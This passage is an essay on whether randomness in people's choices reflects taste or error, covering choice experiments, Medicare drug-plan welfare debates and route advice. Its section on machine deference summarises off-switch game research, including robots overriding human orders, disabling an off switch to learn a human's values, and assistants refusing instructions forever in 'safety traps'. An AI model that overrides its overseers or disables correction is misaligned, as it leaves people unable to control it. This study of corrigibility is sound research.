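On average, learning how people plan worked better than assuming the wrong thing about them. But without the initial training on a perfect planner, the second version obtained only 2.6% of the possible reward. It still predicted a perfect planner's moves in new grids with 72% accuracy, against 64% for the version with that training. The version that predicted better had therefore learned a nearly worthless reward, as Christiano's argument would lead us to expect.

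The neural network also introduced errors. For a simulated person who planned perfectly, replacing the network with an exact calculation raised the result from about 87% to 98%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. But their exact calculation assumed nearly perfect planning and obtained only 8.7% for the overconfident person with noise, so it helps only when the assumption about the person is roughly right.

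This partly answers Armstrong and Mindermann by showing that weak assumptions can be enough in simple tasks, but the assumptions still come from outside the data. The simulated people also did plan the same way in every grid, while real people may use a different rule of thumb for each kind of task.

### Tasks with a known goal

The analyst knows the reward in some real settings, such as games. In chess, as Rawat and Rust note, a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Unless the player is trying to lose, a move that turns a winning position into a losing one is an error, whatever else the player values.

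The goal in professional tennis is almost as clear, so Anderson, Rust and their co-authors could attribute the players' suboptimal play to distorted beliefs. An analyst who did not know the goal might have attributed the same play to an unusual taste for certain shots.

Knowing how people err in a game is most useful if they err in the same way elsewhere. But a tennis player with distorted beliefs about serving may have accurate beliefs about mortgages. An analyst who applies an error model from a game to other decisions makes the same assumption as Shah and colleagues, with less reason to expect it to hold.

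### Asking the same question again

When an analyst doesn't know what people are trying to achieve, they can repeat a question and see whether the answers change. As with the commuters observed on two mornings, this separates lasting taste from variation within a person. Suppose 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B. If the split comes from lasting tastes, everyone gives the same answer twice. If everyone instead has the same 70% chance of choosing A and draws a fresh shock each time, only 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, give the same answer twice.

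The 58% alone isn't enough to distinguish fresh taste from error, but the timing of the repetition is another clue, because some causes last longer than others.

| Source of the variation | Question repeated much later | Question repeated at once |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting difference in taste | Same answer | Same answer |
| Passing mood or information | Answer may change | Same answer |
| Misjudgement that the person does not reconsider | Answer may change | Same answer |
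| Slip at the moment of choosing | Answer may change | Answer may change |
| Deliberate mixing | Answer may change | Answer may change |

The logit formula does not specify how quickly shocks are redrawn. An analyst has to make an assumption about this before treating immediately repeated choices as evidence for or against any interpretation of the shock.

### Eighty students and ten pairs of lotteries

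Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, used both kinds of repetition in an experiment. They asked 80 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, to choose between lotteries. Each lottery paid a number of tokens that depended on the roll of a four-sided die, and 20 tokens were worth a dollar.

The students first saw ten pairs of lotteries, each repeated at widely spaced intervals without warning. Later they saw seven of the pairs again, each three times in a row, and the researchers told them about the repetition. The researchers paid each student for one randomly selected round from these two parts, so nobody could combine payoffs from different lotteries by choosing differently in different rounds.

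In three of the ten pairs, one lottery was at least as good in every respect. In three more, one lottery was clearly better, though not on every possible roll. The other four were hard choices, such as 38, 38, 38 or 77 tokens against 16, 16, 94 or 94. The table shows how many students changed their answer at least once in three repetitions.

| Pair of lotteries | Difference in average payout, in tokens | Repetitions far apart | Repetitions in a row |
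|---|---|---|---|
| 17, 17, 18, 18 or 17 for certain | 0.5 | 6% | Not asked |
| 23, 23, 30, 30 or 5, 5, 5, 31 | 15 | 3% | 1% |
| 38, 38, 38, 77 or 16, 16, 94, 94 | 7.25 | 39% | 48% |
| 10, 10, 90, 90 or 32, 45, 45, 56 | 5.5 | 45% | 45% |
| 6, 84, 105, 200 or 54, 60, 117, 135 | 7.25 | 48% | 33% |
| 13, 30, 51, 81 or 19, 32, 38, 86 | 0 | 51% | 38% |

Across all the pairs, 90% of students changed at least one answer when the repetitions were far apart, and 71% did when the repetitions came in a row.

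The first pair roughly shows how often students slipped, since nobody who likes money should prefer 17 tokens to a chance of 18. If every student slips with probability e on each choice, the share who change an answer in three tries is 3e(1 − e). A share of 6% means e is about 2%. Slips at that rate can't explain why 33% to 51% of students changed an answer in the hard pairs.

Logit errors that depend only on average payout don't explain the pattern either. For 6% of people to change their answer at a gap of half a token, σ would have to be about 0.13 tokens. With that σ, almost nobody would change their answer at a gap of 7.25 tokens, but 39% did.

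People who dislike risk may see the two hard lotteries as nearly equal, so Agranov and Ortoleva used a separate investment task to estimate each student's attitude to risk. Even after they controlled for the differences in expected utility that these estimates implied, whether a choice was hard remained the strongest predictor of students changing it. A single investment decision is a rough measure of risk attitude, but it would have to be very rough to explain such a large difference.

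Random expected utility, in which the person's whole attitude to risk varies, does better. The person draws a new utility function for money on each occasion. Every such function gives more money a higher utility, so the person never takes the dominated lottery, but the lottery they prefer in a hard pair can change. This fits the answers given far apart. It fits the answers given in a row only if the person's attitude to risk changes within seconds.

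Of the 80 students, 18 changed answers only when the repetitions were far apart, which fits changing taste or misjudgement. Another 49 changed answers in both parts, and Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that these students randomized on purpose. They acknowledge that the data do not rule out a new shock for every question, even one the person knows is a repeat. An economist who takes the logit model literally can therefore still attribute the changes to real payoffs, though it is hard to say what hidden information could have arrived between two identical questions about a die.

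People who are still discovering what they like also change their minds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of a viewer who tries several film genres before settling on thrillers. This kind of learning should make answers steadier over time. Agranov and Ortoleva think it is unlikely to explain the students' changes, because most were still changing their answers late in the experiment.

### Mixing on purpose

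In one of the widely spaced repetitions of each pair, the students could also pay one token (five cents) to have a computer toss a coin between the lotteries instead of choosing themselves. 29% paid at least once, nearly always in a hard pair. Someone who maximises expected utility would never pay for the toss, because it is worth the average of the two lotteries, which can't be more than the better one is worth.

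In a final questionnaire, 79% of students who had changed answers in a row said they had done so deliberately, typically mentioning hedging or diversification.

Choosing at random can reflect a genuine preference. Agranov and Ortoleva describe a model in which a person values each lottery using several utility functions and goes by the lowest value. Suppose the first lottery is as good as a certain 10 dollars under one utility function and a certain 4 dollars under another, while the second lottery is worth 4 and 10 dollars respectively. The person then values each lottery at 4 dollars. A coin toss between them is worth more than 4 dollars under both functions, so the person prefers the toss to either lottery.

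But a deliberate choice can still be a mistake. Spreading one's choices is sensible when every choice pays, because the good results offset the bad ones. Here only one round paid, so a student who chose one lottery twice and the other once received a single lottery, selected at random. Some students may have wanted that, while others may have misapplied a sensible rule. The questionnaire shows that they meant to mix, but not whether they would have wanted to after thinking about the payment rule.

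Shorter versions of the experiment suggest that the behaviour is not limited to small gambles. When the researchers raised the stakes tenfold for one hard pair, half of the participants still changed their answer across three consecutive tries. 34% did so when choosing between amounts of money at different dates, and 42% when choosing how to divide money among participants.

In *Ranges of Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2023), participants compared a fixed option with a series of alternatives and could randomise in each comparison. Most randomised in most questions, even as the value of the alternative varied over a very large range. Near-indifference is hard to reconcile with this result, because it should disappear once one option becomes clearly more valuable.

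Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* reaches a different conclusion, based on an experiment designed to separate explanations for why people choose mixtures. Most of the mixing came from stochastic choice. A preference for mixing risks, or an inability to compare the options, accounted for only a small proportion. A person with noisy judgement might pick a coin toss for the same reason that they sometimes pick the worse lottery. Choosing to randomise therefore doesn't show that people value randomness, and a researcher who adds an entropy bonus to people's rewards would need better evidence than that choice.

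### What answer times can add

The time someone takes to answer gives the analyst a second measurement. The drift diffusion model, which Ratcliff introduced in 1978, describes a person who gathers noisy evidence until one option seems good enough. Let X(t) be the evidence collected by time t in favour of A over B. It starts at zero and changes by

X(t) − X(t−1) = α · (u(A) − u(B)) + noise,

where u is the value of an option and α is how efficiently the person turns a difference in value into evidence. The person chooses A when X reaches a threshold b, and B when it reaches −b.

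If the steps are small and the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, the probability of choosing A is

1 / (1 + exp(−2αb · [u(A) − u(B)])).

This is the logit formula with σ equal to 1/(2αb). Here the person errs in judging the options, and someone who demands more evidence before deciding makes fewer mistakes.

Answer times can help separate reliability from strength of preference for the two annotators who chose the same answer 90% and 60% of the time, which their choices alone could not do. In this model, if the annotators differ only in their thresholds, the first annotator's must be 5.4 times as high, and their average decision takes about 22 times as long. If the thresholds are equal and the first annotator receives stronger evidence, they decide in about a quarter less time.

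The model does not completely separate competence from intensity, because both have the same effect on choices and response times. Stronger evidence can mean that the annotator cares more about the difference, or that α is larger and the annotator grasps the difference more quickly.

Decision time can help separate a fixed preference with noisy judgement from a preference that varies. If the gap in value is fixed and the thresholds are equal, the model predicts that the driver takes as long on average to choose B as to choose A. Suppose instead that the gap varies with Gumbel shocks, and that the driver decides faster when the gap is larger. If A is better by 1 on average, A's advantage exceeds 2 in 37% of choices of A, but B's advantage exceeds 2 in only 18% of choices of B, so choices of B tend to be slower. But a driver who pays less attention on some mornings would also choose B more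 slowly on average, so slow choices of B are only weak evidence of changing taste.

Agranov and Ortoleva consider the drift diffusion model incompatible with their results, because closeness in expected utility did little to predict which answers changed. Some of what times can reveal does not depend on that model, however. Let D be the value of A minus the value of B as a person feels it at the moment of choice, with any shock included. Assume only that people answer faster the larger the difference is, in either direction, and that the same relation between time and difference holds for everyone. Everyone who has chosen A before a given deadline then has a D above some number v, and everyone who has chosen B has a D below −v. The average of D is

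E[D] = ∫ [P(D > v) − P(D < −v)] dv,

where v runs from zero upwards. If more people have chosen A than B at every possible deadline, the expression in brackets is never negative and the average favours A. This holds for any distribution of shocks.

In the population where 70% prefer A by 1 unit and 30% prefer B by 10, a logit fitted to error-free choices wrongly gives A the higher average value. The analyst could learn from response times that the majority's choice may not have the higher average. The people who prefer B answer first, so at early deadlines 30% have chosen B and nobody has chosen A, and A overtakes B only later. To show that B has the higher average, the analyst would also need to know how much faster people answer for each extra unit of value.

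Response times measure how strongly people favored an option when they chose it, even if they favored it by mistake. Someone who is confidently wrong about the Linda problem may answer quickly, and the method would count this as a strong preference. An annotator may also answer slowly just because the two texts are long.

### Choices people want to take back

Another way to identify an error is to ask the person who made it. The statistician Leonard Savage wrote in 1954 that he had corrected an error by reversing one of his own preferences. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) turned this idea into an experiment. They define a violation of a rule as a mistake if the person would not maintain the violation after understanding the rule and the choices that broke it.

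The researchers first asked participants which rules they wanted their choices to follow. One of the six main rules was transitivity, which requires someone who chooses A over B and B over C to choose A over C. Another was consistency, which requires someone who chooses one lottery over another to do so every time. To make the question matter, the researchers let a selected rule determine a relevant choice for the participant. Participants then chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30, in questions likely to lead them to break the rules. Finally, the researchers showed participants any conflict between their choices and a rule they had selected. Participants could change the choices, give up the rule, do some of both or leave everything as it was.

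Participants wanted the rules to choose for them around 85% of the time. They selected reversed versions, such as a rule that C should beat A when A beats B and B beats C, only about 10% of the time, so they were not just agreeing to every rule they were offered. Yet those who wanted a rule broke it about as often as those who didn't want it.

When participants saw that their lottery choices conflicted with a rule they had endorsed, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases and gave up the rule in 13%. Under Nielsen and Rehbeck's definition, the 47% are mistakes and the 13% look more like preferences. In just over a third of cases, participants kept both the rule and the choices that violated it, which makes those conflicts harder to classify.

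The results show that people regard many of their own choices as errors, which a model with perfect agents can't accommodate, but they don't measure what share of logit noise is error. The researchers chose questions that tend to produce violations, and most of the rules concern how different choices fit together, so a person can break them without any random variation in their choices. The consistency rule is closer to the driver's 27%, but Nielsen and Rehbeck say their experiment cannot identify a preference for randomisation. A student who mixed on purpose in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment might reject the consistency rule and have nothing to correct.

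The method also assumes that the revised choice better reflects what the person wants. Nielsen and Rehbeck defend this by arguing that people have more information when they revise. That is reasonable, but it is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say a record of choices cannot provide. In an online follow-up, participants with lower scores on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to revise their choices to fit the rule. They may have made more mistakes initially, or been easier to persuade.

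Persuasion is a concern throughout this research. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments on whether such violations are mistakes, and notes that both main approaches involve some form of education or "preaching". Armstrong and Mindermann cite an older example from Slovic and Tversky, who in 1974 argued with participants about which answer to a well-known pair of gambles was rational. Some participants changed their minds. If the argument participants hear can change their judgment, researchers need to present both sides before treating a revision as the correction of an error.

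An annotator's judgement can be tested in this way only if it could violate a principle. For example, someone who thinks Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller can retract that answer after seeing the rule that two things can't be more likely to be true together than either is alone. But if an annotator prefers one poem on Monday and another on Tuesday, the only principle violated is consistency, which the annotator may see no reason to follow.

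## Whether the shock counts in welfare and advice

The evidence is rarely enough to tell how much of a person's noise is error, but anyone who gives advice or regulates people's options has to assume some answer. Suppose an adviser can make the driver take route A every morning. The driver has been taking A 73% of the time, the rewards are again 1 for A and 0 for B, and σ is 1.

### Overriding the driver

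Suppose the shock is a real payoff that the driver sees and the adviser does not. If the driver chooses freely, the average payoff is the soft value of the choice, which is 1.31. If the adviser imposes A, the driver gets 1 + ε(A), which averages 1 because the shocks average zero. The driver therefore loses an average of 0.31 units a morning.

If the shock is error, the driver averages 0.73 units a morning when left alone and gets 1 when the adviser imposes A, a gain of 0.27. The record of trips is the same whether or not the shock is error.

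The adviser changes the route only on the 27% of mornings when the driver would have taken B, so the whole loss or gain comes from those mornings. Correcting an error gains 1 unit, the gap between the routes. Overriding an informed choice of B loses 0.313/0.269, or 1.16 units, on average. We can check this from the average shock on a chosen action. On mornings when the informed driver picks B, B yields 1.31 on average. Route A yields an average of 1 over all mornings and 1.31 on the mornings when the driver picks it, which leaves an average of 0.15 on the rest. The difference is 1.16 units.

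The truth may be a mixture. Let the driver have no special information on a share q of mornings and take B on 27% of them by mistake. On the remaining mornings the driver has real information, which also favours B 27% of the time. Then q is also the share of trips along B that are errors. For each trip along B, imposing A gains q × 1 and costs (1 − q) × 1.16, so it pays only if

q > 1.16 / (1 + 1.16) = 0.54.

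The adviser therefore has to believe that more than 54% of the trips along B are mistakes. This threshold depends on how much better A is on average, as the table shows for σ = 1.

| Value of A minus value of B | Trips along B | Cost of overriding an informed trip | Gain from correcting an error | Share of errors above which imposing A pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 1.26 | 0.5 | 72% |
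| 1 | 27% | 1.16 | 1 | 54% |
| 2 | 12% | 1.06 | 2 | 35% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 1.00 | 5 | 17% |

When A is far better on average, interfering is easy to justify in the model, because an informed trip along B rarely beats A by much more than 1 unit. This follows from the assumed distribution of the shocks, and real reasons for choosing B can be much stronger. If an accident makes A worse by 10 units on 27% of informed mornings, and A is better by 5.05 units on the others, A is still better by 1 unit on average and the driver still takes it 73% of the time. But overriding an informed trip along B now loses the driver 10 units, and the threshold rises to 91%. The adviser cannot tell from the 73% alone which threshold applies.

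An adviser who recommends A and leaves the decision to the driver needs much less certainty. Suppose only 20% of trips along B are errors. With the Gumbel shocks restored, the recommendation helps if it prevents errors at more than 4.7 times the rate at which it deters informed trips. A reminder that A is usually faster might achieve this, since a driver who has just heard about an accident on A has a reason to ignore the reminder.

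Route advice based on inferred rewards already exists on a large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate a route preference function with 360 million parameters. Its recommendations improved global route quality by 16–24%, and Rawat and Rust know of no larger published use of inverse reinforcement learning in a real setting. A navigation app can use such estimates well without deciding what the noise is, because a driver who knows better can leave the suggested route, an option people lose when an adviser imposes A.

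### The log-sum and the value of more options

Economists face the adviser's choice whenever they judge whether a policy makes people better off. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark's very high tax on new cars. Gillingham and co-authors (2022) estimated what Danish car owners want and concluded that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher tax on fuel, would benefit most citizens, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Such a calculation needs a measure of what a set of options is worth to the people choosing from it.

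Economists usually measure welfare in a logit model with the soft value, which they call the log-sum in this use. Dividing it by the reward a person loses per euro of cost converts it to money, and σ cancels as it did for the value of a minute. If a euro of toll lowers the driver's reward by 0.5, then closing route B costs the driver €0.63 a morning by the log-sum. An economist who read the shock as error would report that the closure saves the driver €0.54 a morning.

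Any new product that people buy makes them better off on average, as measured by the log-sum. A product that takes a share p of the market raises the log-sum by −σ log(1 − p), so one with a 5% share adds about 0.05σ per buyer, even if it is worse than its rivals in every respect the analyst recorded. As with the repainted buses, 50 identical insurance plans are worth log 50, or 3.91 units, more than one such plan by this measure, but the other 49 add nothing if the shocks are errors.

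Keane, Ketcham and colleagues (2019) point out in *Evaluating Consumers' Choices of Medicare Part D Plans* that nobody can make a choice that lowers their own welfare in the conventional model, since a large enough shock can justify any purchase. A policy that simplifies a market by removing options can then only do harm. They cite Berry and Pakes (2007), who find it unintuitive, even for perfectly rational consumers, that welfare always rises with the number of options. Some economists have responded with models that have no separate shock for each product, though these are hard to estimate. The adjustments that Ackerberg and Rysman proposed for crowded markets also reduce the welfare gain attributed to new products, but still count any remaining shock as a payoff.

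A regulator can face exactly the same problem as the adviser. For example, in a market with 25 plans worth 1 unit each and 25 worth 0, buyers who follow the logit formula with σ = 1 pick one of the better plans 73% of the time. If the regulator removes the 25 worse plans, the log-sum falls by 0.31, but the average systematic reward rises by 0.27.

### The dispute over Medicare drug plans

Economists have argued over these two answers in the market for Medicare drug plans. Medicare is the American public health insurance programme mainly for older people, and since 2006 its Part D has let enrollees buy subsidised prescription drug plans from private insurers. In 2009 each region had 50 plans on average, which differed in their premiums and in how much of each drug's price the patient paid.

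Researchers can calculate what a person's drugs would have cost under every available plan. Ketcham (2014), in *Modeling and Evaluating Consumers' Prescription Drug Plans Choices in Medicare Part D*, reported that in the first five years of Part D the average beneficiary could have saved between $292 and $520 by buying the same drugs under another plan. He asked whether people were too confused to find the cheapest plan or were paying for better service and protection against risk.

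Jason Abaluck and Jonathan Gruber had argued that buyers were confused in a 2011 study of the programme's first year. According to Keane and colleagues, Abaluck and Gruber found that up to 70% of seniors could have chosen a cheaper plan without taking on more risk. They fitted a logit model in which a plan's value depends on its premium, the buyer's expected pharmacy spending, the variance of that spending, other financial features such as the deductible, and measures of quality. A well-informed buyer should give a dollar of premium the same weight as a dollar of pharmacy spending, and should give the deductible no separate weight, because its effect is already included in the expected spending and the variance. In the estimates, people reacted far more strongly to premiums than to pharmacy costs and attached value to financial details that should not have mattered.

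This evidence of error concerns the systematic part of the model, but calculating a welfare loss also requires deciding whether the shock counts as welfare. In their 2011 study, Abaluck and Gruber counted only the systematic part, and so treated the entire logit shock as error. They also treated any value that buyers placed on an insurer's brand as a mistake. Keane and colleagues report that these two decisions account for most of the welfare loss in that study.

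If a woman pays $400 more than she needs to because she prefers a particular insurer, Abaluck and Gruber count the $400 as a loss, provided the plans are equally risky. Under the conventional accounting, something about the insurer must be worth at least $400 to her.

Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers (2016), in *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly*, tried to avoid assuming a particular formula for utility. They looked for people who had chosen a dominated plan, meaning another available plan was at least as good in every relevant respect and better in one. No consistent preference over those features can explain such a choice. They found that 79% of enrolment decisions from 2006 to 2010 satisfied basic axioms of consumer theory.

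That result depends heavily on which features researchers treat as relevant. When Ketcham and colleagues assumed that people care only about premiums, pharmacy costs and risk, 75% of buyers had chosen a dominated plan in 2006. When they added brand to the list, the figure dropped to 20%. The test therefore replaces a disagreement about the shock with one about which features to list.

In a reply also titled *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly*, Abaluck and Gruber (2016) called such tests inherently conservative at detecting mistakes. For example, with brand on the list, the woman who overpays by $400 passes as long as her insurer offers no better plan, even if all she knows about the insurer is its name. Abaluck and Gruber also report that their model passes the specification checks that Ketcham and colleagues proposed. In the working-paper version, *The Robustness of Tests for Consumer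 Choice Inconsistencies* (2015), they add that a model with choice inconsistencies forecasts new data substantially better than one without.

The forecasts support the claim that buyers give premiums too much weight. They don't support counting the shock as error, because the logit makes the same forecasts whether or not the shock is part of the buyer's welfare.

Keane and colleagues tried to divide the shock between the two sides. They first allowed for three types of buyer. One type follows both of the rules that Abaluck and Gruber tested. Another ignores irrelevant financial details but may give premiums and pharmacy costs different weights, and the last may break both rules. The model gives each person a probability of belonging to each type, which depends partly on age, dementia and depression. Separating the types matters because, if buyers' tastes differ, estimates from a single logit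 fitted to everyone can violate the rules even when every buyer follows them.

They then estimated the shocks behind each person's choice. A computer drew many sets of shocks, kept those that would have led to that choice, and averaged them. The researchers measured how much of these averages the insurer's brand explained, and counted that part as taste and the rest as error.

A study of about 525,000 people's choices between 2006 and 2010 found that the average welfare loss from poor choices was small, though people with dementia or depression lost more. Policies that simplified the menu of plans helped some people and harmed others, with a small average benefit. These results support neither the simple account in which removing options can only do harm nor the one in which it can do a great deal of good.

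The division between taste and error is still an assumption. Keane and colleagues mention a customer who has had a very good experience with one insurer as an example of a shock that reflects taste. But their calculation gives a brand the same value for every buyer, so it treats this customer's loyalty as error. If advertising leads everyone to overrate an insurer, the calculation counts the overrating as taste. Keane and colleagues suggest letting a brand's value vary with people's characteristics, which would fix the first problem but not the second.

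Health records offer some independent evidence of error. People with dementia chose plans that were dominated on expected cost and risk alone about 3 to 5 percentage points more often than people of the same age with neither dementia nor depression. Dementia is unlikely to give someone a taste for paying more, so this difference probably reflects error. But the rate was 72% even among healthy 66-year-olds, and the comparison does not show how much of that was error and how much was brand loyalty.

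### When a machine should defer

A machine that assists people faces the same problem, and it may also be able to stop them from correcting it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is considering an action worth U to a human. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but only the human knows U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

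Suppose the robot thinks U is equally likely to be 2 or −1. Acting at once is worth 0.5 on average. A human who never errs will allow the action when U is 2 and stop it when U is −1, so waiting is worth 1 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

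The robot benefits from waiting only because the human's response depends on U. If the robot were switched off at random, the value of waiting would be a weighted average of the values of acting and stopping, which can't exceed the higher of the two.

They then let the human err. The human allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/σ)), the logit formula with stopping as the other option. With σ at 1, waiting is worth 0.75 in the example, which is still better than acting. Once σ exceeds about 2.4, acting at once is better, and with σ at 4, waiting is worth only 0.40. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, the advantage of waiting over the better alternative is

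v · E[slope] − |m| · P(correction).

The slope is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as U rises, and a correction is any response that overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the value that would be lost if corrections came at random. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's response follows U. A robot that is certain of U has a variance of zero, so it will wait only for a human who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

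Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that has no idea what people want can't choose a useful action to propose. The result also assumes that the human's response is the robot's only source of information. A robot that could learn about U some other way might disable the switch, find out, and then decide.

In this game, the noise in the human's response is pure error. Suppose instead that it consists of real payoffs from going ahead and from stopping, which only the human can see. With σ at 4, the human still presses the switch as often as before at each value of U, but waiting is now worth 3.10 instead of 0.40. A robot that treats the noise as error will therefore take over when one that treats it as information would wait.

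Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, consider a robot that can learn what a human wants from a series of orders. In the earlier Bayesian example, two choices of A followed by one of B left the analyst 73% sure that the driver preferred A. A robot that received those choices as orders would take A despite the third order, which was for B, for an expected gain of 0.46 units over obeying.

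Milli and colleagues prove that a robot of this kind does at least as well on average as one that follows every order. Following every order is the best policy only if the human never errs. As the robot receives more orders, it learns the human's rewards and eventually obeys only when the order is the best available action. A more error-prone human gains more from such a robot in the long run, but the gains take longer to appear because each order is less informative.

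The two papers' advice is consistent, though it seems opposite. Both treat the human's noise as error, and in both the robot should defer while it can still learn something important from the human's choices. The robot in the off-switch game faces a single decision and has much left to learn. The robot that has received thousands of orders already knows what the human wants, so it learns almost nothing from a surprising order except that the human has made a mistake.

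This reasoning fails if the robot doesn't know which features of the world the human cares about. In their simulations, a robot that lacked some of these features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that followed every order. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient, and it still learned the right rewards in the end. In the driver's case, the missing feature is an accident on A. A robot that has learned that A is usually better will override every choice of B, and if those choices were informed, it will leave the driver 0.31 units worse off each morning, just as the adviser did.

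Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect missing features. Nearly any single order is the best choice under some reward function, so a robot that has seen only one order and uses the best-fitting reward should nearly always agree with it. If the robot often disagrees with orders taken one at a time during a trial period, it is probably missing a feature and should simply obey. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this rule improved results when features were missing and did no harm when none were. It would not help the driver, though, because with only two routes, a preference for B can always explain an order to take B.

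Later work has questioned the conditions for deference. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that an AI system might not value learning at all, and that one that does might not learn our actual preferences. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when the human makes errors, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

Knowledge can also be split so that the human and the AI system each see only part of the situation, as in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). The system always defers to a human who is better informed and never to one who is less informed. Between those extremes, giving the human more information can make the system less willing to defer. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig, 2026) studies an assistant that can refuse an instruction in order to prevent harm. The model has "safety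 traps", in which the assistant keeps avoiding harm forever and the human never reaches the goal.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) emphasises that an agent's deference to a human weakens if the human is irrational or the agent is overconfident. It also describes Thornley's proposal for an agent that has no preference between a shorter and a longer run. Such an agent could accept being switched off even if it were certain of its objective, so its designers could leave open whether human noise is error. They would still need to settle that question before letting the agent overrule ordinary instructions.

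### Whether there is an error-free chooser to find

Calling a choice an error implies that the person would have chosen differently without the error. Keane and colleagues express this using a distinction from Kahneman and co-authors (1997) between decision utility, which drives a person's choice, and hedonic utility, which the person gets from the result. An adviser who corrects errors tries to increase the person's hedonic utility.

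A sceptic can doubt that people have a complete set of preferences underneath their errors. Without haste, habits and inattention, the driver might still have no way of deciding between the two roads. Benavoli and colleagues describe people who cannot compare the options in front of them. Removing every slip would not change that, so for these people the share q in the adviser's calculation has no true value.

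In the Medicare dispute, rationality requires a buyer to treat a dollar of premium like a dollar spent at the pharmacy, but it doesn't determine how much a reliable insurer is worth to the buyer or how much risk to accept. A buyer who has never thought about these questions may have no preference for the analyst to recover. An analyst who assumes one is then making the decision for the buyer.

Keane and colleagues fill the gap by assuming that confused buyers have the same distribution of true preferences as the type who follow the rules. They call this a strong assumption and note that an early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, for example, might make someone more averse to risk. They add that welfare analysis is generally impossible without some strong assumption. That is a fair reason to make one, but it does not show that the confused buyers ever had those preferences.

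Bernheim and Rangel (2009) proposed a way to talk about mistakes without assuming an inner chooser. They sort choices into "suspect" and "non-suspect" and treat only the non-suspect ones as a guide to welfare. The analyst then relies on choices that real people made under good conditions, and doesn't have to reconstruct hidden preferences. Keane and colleagues cite Bronnenberg and co-authors (2015), who treated pharmacists as experts on aspirin. Pharmacists pay extra for brand-name aspirin far less often than other people do, which suggests that many other buyers would stop paying for the brand if they knew what pharmacists know. Handel and Kolstad (2015) found that people who knew that two health plans gave access to the same providers were more likely to choose the one with the high deductible.

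This approach works best where people are missing a fact. It is less reliable in complicated markets, where, as Keane and colleagues point out, it is hard to say who the experts are. Experts may also have biases of their own, or want different things from everyone else. Even where the approach is reliable, sorting choices doesn't always show which option to recommend. An adviser could set aside every trip the driver made without knowing about the roadworks on A. But if the driver knows everything the adviser knows and still takes B on one morning in four, the remaining choices favour A on some days and B on others, and give the adviser no reason to overrule either.
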